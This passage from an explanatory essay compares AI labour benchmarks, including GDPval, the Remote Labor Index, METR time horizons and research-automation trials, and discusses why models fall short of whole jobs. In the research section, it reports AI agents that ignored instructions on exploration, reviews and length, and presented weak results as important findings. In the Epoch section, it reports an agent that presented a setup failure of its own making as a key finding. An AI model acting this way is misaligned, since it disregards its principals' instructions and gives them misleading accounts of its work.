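OpenAI created *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation in a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

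For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and ranked them, spending over an hour on each comparison. Some may have guessed which work came from a model, since models have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models, matching or beating the human professional 47.6 percent of the time.

Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a 74 percent rate of wins or ties against professionals, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. At the same tie rate, a model equal to the professionals would win or tie 57 percent of the time (43 percent wins plus 14 percent ties). The graders therefore preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professionals' on average.

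Newer models have probably improved on this. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by over 100 points on GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of direct comparisons. But Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses a language model to compare models' outputs with each other, not with human work. The lead therefore doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with professionals.

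GDPval probably contains few rare tasks. Reviewers rated how representative each task was of its occupation, and 30 tasks per occupation can't cover many of the unusual parts of a job. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each prompt supplies the full context, but in real work, finding out what the task is can take much of the effort. Performance fell when the researchers supplied less context.

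A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are. GPT-5.2 Pro lost 26 percent of its comparisons, and a loss could mean that graders slightly preferred the professional's layout or that the model made an error serious enough to lose a company a client.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from finished freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, each with a brief, any files needed for the job and the finished product. They kept 240 projects, which had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

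In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. In another, the client wants an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. About 40 projects came from a search for uncommon kinds of digital work, so the index samples rare tasks more directly than GDPval does.

Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system in 2025, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects.

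Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other over 94 percent of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because the evaluators rejected nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

By mid-2026, the scores had risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had scored by then. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's score would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

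The Center for AI Safety also published three examples of the models' work, and no client would have accepted any of Fable 5's. Its ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
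| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Mean human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Graders' question | Whose work is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

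### Why the scores differ so much

The kind of output probably explains most of the difference. Brand and Burnham note that AI systems are weaker at multimedia work than at text, and the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of multimedia work. The designers excluded work that evaluators can't inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. They also excluded physical work, jobs that require talking to clients and jobs whose results take months to appear. The 15.8 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work AI systems can do.

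Poor tools also held the models back, but they weren't the main problem. In the first round, a model had one hour per project and little relevant software. Models that worked on a Linux desktop couldn't run programs such as Photoshop. The evaluators later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent.

For the mid-2026 results, each model had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from this harness. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 with much the same harness, which suggests that the model also mattered. However, the Center allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

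The results don't suggest that the models did poorly on the freelance projects because those projects were longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the longer ones. Transcribing music is fairly quick for a skilled person but still beyond the models, while models can do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The models succeeded on few projects, so a modest effect of length could be hard to see.

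### Five tasks out of a hundred

An AI system that scores high on common tasks can still leave a worker with a lot to do. Suppose a worker's 40-hour week has 100 tasks of 24 minutes each, and an AI system reliably does 95 of them. The time saved depends on whether anyone can recognise the other five and hand them to the worker.

| What happens to the five failures | Worker's hours per week | Wrong results that nobody catches |
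|---|---|---|
| The system hands over exactly those five | 2 | 0 |
| It hands over those five and ten others | 6 | 0 |
| It gives no warning, and the worker checks all 100 results for 6 minutes each | 12 | 0 |
| It gives no warning, and each check takes 12 minutes | 22 | 0 |
| It gives no warning, and nobody checks | 0 | 5 |

In the first case, one person could handle the remaining work from 20 such jobs, but if each check takes 12 minutes, she couldn't handle the work from two. In the last case, if each wrong result takes eight hours to correct, the corrections take 40 hours a week, as long as the original job, even though the job looks fully automated.

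Rare tasks may also take longer than common ones. If the five rare tasks take two hours each, they fill ten of the 40 hours, so even a system that hands them to the worker perfectly can save at most three quarters of the worker's time.

A manager can easily reserve the five tasks for a person if they are the same every week. In a long tail, they may change from week to week, so the system or the worker has to detect that a task is unusual. Most models in the radiology exam were poor at abstaining at the right times. Someone also has to be free to take over, which was a problem for Waymo when many cars needed help at once.

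AI systems are still bad at recognising unacceptable freelance work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models' results. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. So at most about 35 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were acceptable to the human evaluators (6.25 ÷ 17.9). The figure for Opus 4.8 is at most 44 percent.

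The Center explains that checking a 3D model requires opening and inspecting it in the right program, which takes the same computer skills that the AI workers lack. The critic may also have made the judge's task harder. If workers revise their results until they pass an AI critic's review, the remaining faults are more likely to be ones that AI systems miss. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it is useful for measuring relative progress.

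### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes.

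METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* controls how quickly success declines. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.58. On the same curve, its horizon would be about two minutes at 95 percent reliability and seven seconds at 99 percent. These last figures extrapolate too far to take literally, but they show how much the horizon depends on the reliability a job requires. Few employers would give someone five-hour tasks if half of them came back wrong.

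In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding a model's 50 percent horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR has too few tasks of that length, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of results.

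Longer tasks would help METR measure stronger models at software work, but its time horizon still wouldn't measure performance on a whole job. The method can't summarise a model's ability on the Remote Labor Index in a single number, because project length doesn't predict failure there. Accumulated errors are also unlikely to be the main cause of failure on the index, since longer projects usually give a model more chances to make a mistake and so would fail more often.

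### Good engineering, poor research

Research is a particularly demanding test because a researcher has to decide what to do as well as do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then acted as conference reviewers to grade the agents' work.

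Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions similar to those the authors had taken. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from poor judgment:

- The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, then presented weak negative results as important findings.
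- Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards.
- They spent less than half of their model budget and finished with hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard.
- They ignored instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. In the terms of the worked example, the system recognised the failure but neither fixed it nor handed the problem to a person.

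There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI agents had written the new versions, so they may have favoured their own approach. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and many would also have failed to produce a publishable paper in that time. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another of the researchers, had argued publicly that AI would transform the economy gradually, so the result suits their view. But both rejections were clear, and a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, reproduced almost all the same failures.

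Tests with newer models found a similar division. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece.

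Astra planned one pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

The average somewhat understates performance on Epoch's work as a whole, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually did well enough on the first try and that Epoch now partly automates. Meeting 65 percent of the criteria also doesn't mean doing 65 percent of the work, since the criteria a model fails may be the hardest to meet.

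### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel blames the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience while in use. In his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student leaves after the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. No student gets the practice needed to play well, however good the instructions become. But an employee learns a little from every mistake and may be far more useful after six months.

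On this account, models should do relatively well on isolated tasks but fall behind people over months in the same job. GDPval's results fit the first half. But the Remote Labor Index also consists of isolated projects with complete briefs, and models fail most of them. The freelancers who did these projects already had the skills they needed, averaging more than 2,300 hours of work on Upwork. In principle, developers can give a model comparable practice in training. So a lack of continual learning helps explain why models don't acquire such skills in use, but a model doesn't need to learn on the job to do one of these projects well.

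Neither test measures whether a system improves over months with the same employer, which would test Patel's argument more directly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did receive repeated feedback over several days but used it poorly. They had access to the criticism, so their failure looks more like bad judgment than forgetting. Ignoring earlier instructions is closer to the problem Patel describes.

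### Knowledge that stays in the office

Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because capability is only one of the things that determine how organisations can use AI. He and Kapoor have also argued that much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten. A new employee learns on the job which client needs a phone call before an invoice, or which rule everyone ignores.

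Unwritten local knowledge and slow adoption are a better explanation for GDPval than for the Remote Labor Index. A model can beat professionals at GDPval's fully described tasks and still be unable to do their jobs, because the descriptions include information an employee would have to find. But the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also include all the necessary information, and the evaluators judge only the result, so neither factor can explain why AI systems produced malformed 3D models or unfinished videos.

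In a graphic design task at Epoch, Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's style, but it still produced a cluttered graph, while a designer made a clean, simple one. The examples contained much of the relevant knowledge, but only implicitly, and the model didn't work out what they had in common. Writing down more of this knowledge might not be enough if a model can't also infer unwritten rules from examples.

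Early evidence from paid work also fits Narayanan's view that AI will change jobs rather than suddenly remove them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison alone doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

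### Uneven ability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls models' abilities "jagged" because a model may do expert work on one task and fail an easy, seemingly closely related one. He attributes much of this to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly pictures a space of tasks with many dimensions, in which AI systems have advanced along only a sparse set of directions. A job requires ability in many directions at once, so a system that lacks only a few of them can still fail at it.

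This account fits most of the results. The models did well at engineering but badly at choosing experiments, and Epoch found them better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. It also explains why a project that takes a person longer isn't necessarily harder for a model.

Checkable answers only partly explain which work AI systems do well. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists logos, advertisements and sound effects among the early successes, and no program can easily check whether a logo is good. The systems had specialised tools for generating images and speech, which probably helped. Of the early failures, 45.6 percent involved amateurish work and 35.7 percent involved incomplete results, such as missing files or videos that ended too soon. A program could detect many of the incomplete results, so training should fix some of these weaknesses fairly easily.

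Progress in text-based work also seems broader than Tao suggests. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers in the relevant jobs evaluate AI work on over 3,000 text-based tasks, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations. They found little evidence that ability improves abruptly on small sets of tasks. A model can improve at most tasks together and still be much better at some than others. The tasks came from a standard list of each occupation's tasks, so the result provides little evidence about unusual cases within a job.

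### Covering the tail with training

Supporters of scaling can accept that models are better at some tasks than others and reply that developers will fill the gaps. Developers can build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with files and software. In each one, a model practises one kind of work by reinforcement learning. For example, the model might prepare a company's accounts, and a program, a person or another model would score the results.

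Longer memory would let a system keep information about its employer, and better tools would let it open and inspect its own work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in under eight months as both the models and their tools improved, which supports this argument. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which shows that memory can matter, at least in short games.

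Whether training environments can cover rare kinds of work depends on how much training on one kind helps with others. Suppose each environment teaches only its own kind of work, developers start with the most common kinds, and frequencies follow the power law used earlier for rare facts. After *K* environments, the uncovered share of work is roughly proportional to *K*^−*a*, so halving it takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many environments. That is twice as many if *a* = 1, and about 20 times as many if *a* = 0.23, the value for scholarly concepts. The value for paid work could be quite different.

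If practice in one training environment also improves work in others, developers need far fewer environments. The broad improvement that Mertens and colleagues found could come from such transfer or from developers training models on many kinds of work at once. Patel doubts that training environments lead to general ability. He argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, developers wouldn't need to teach them each program and task in advance. A developer could reasonably answer that people also go to school before they learn on the job.

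Researchers could measure transfer by training a model in environments from some occupations and testing it on others the developer had deliberately left out. They would then have to add more training occupations and see whether the model needed less practice to learn each new one.
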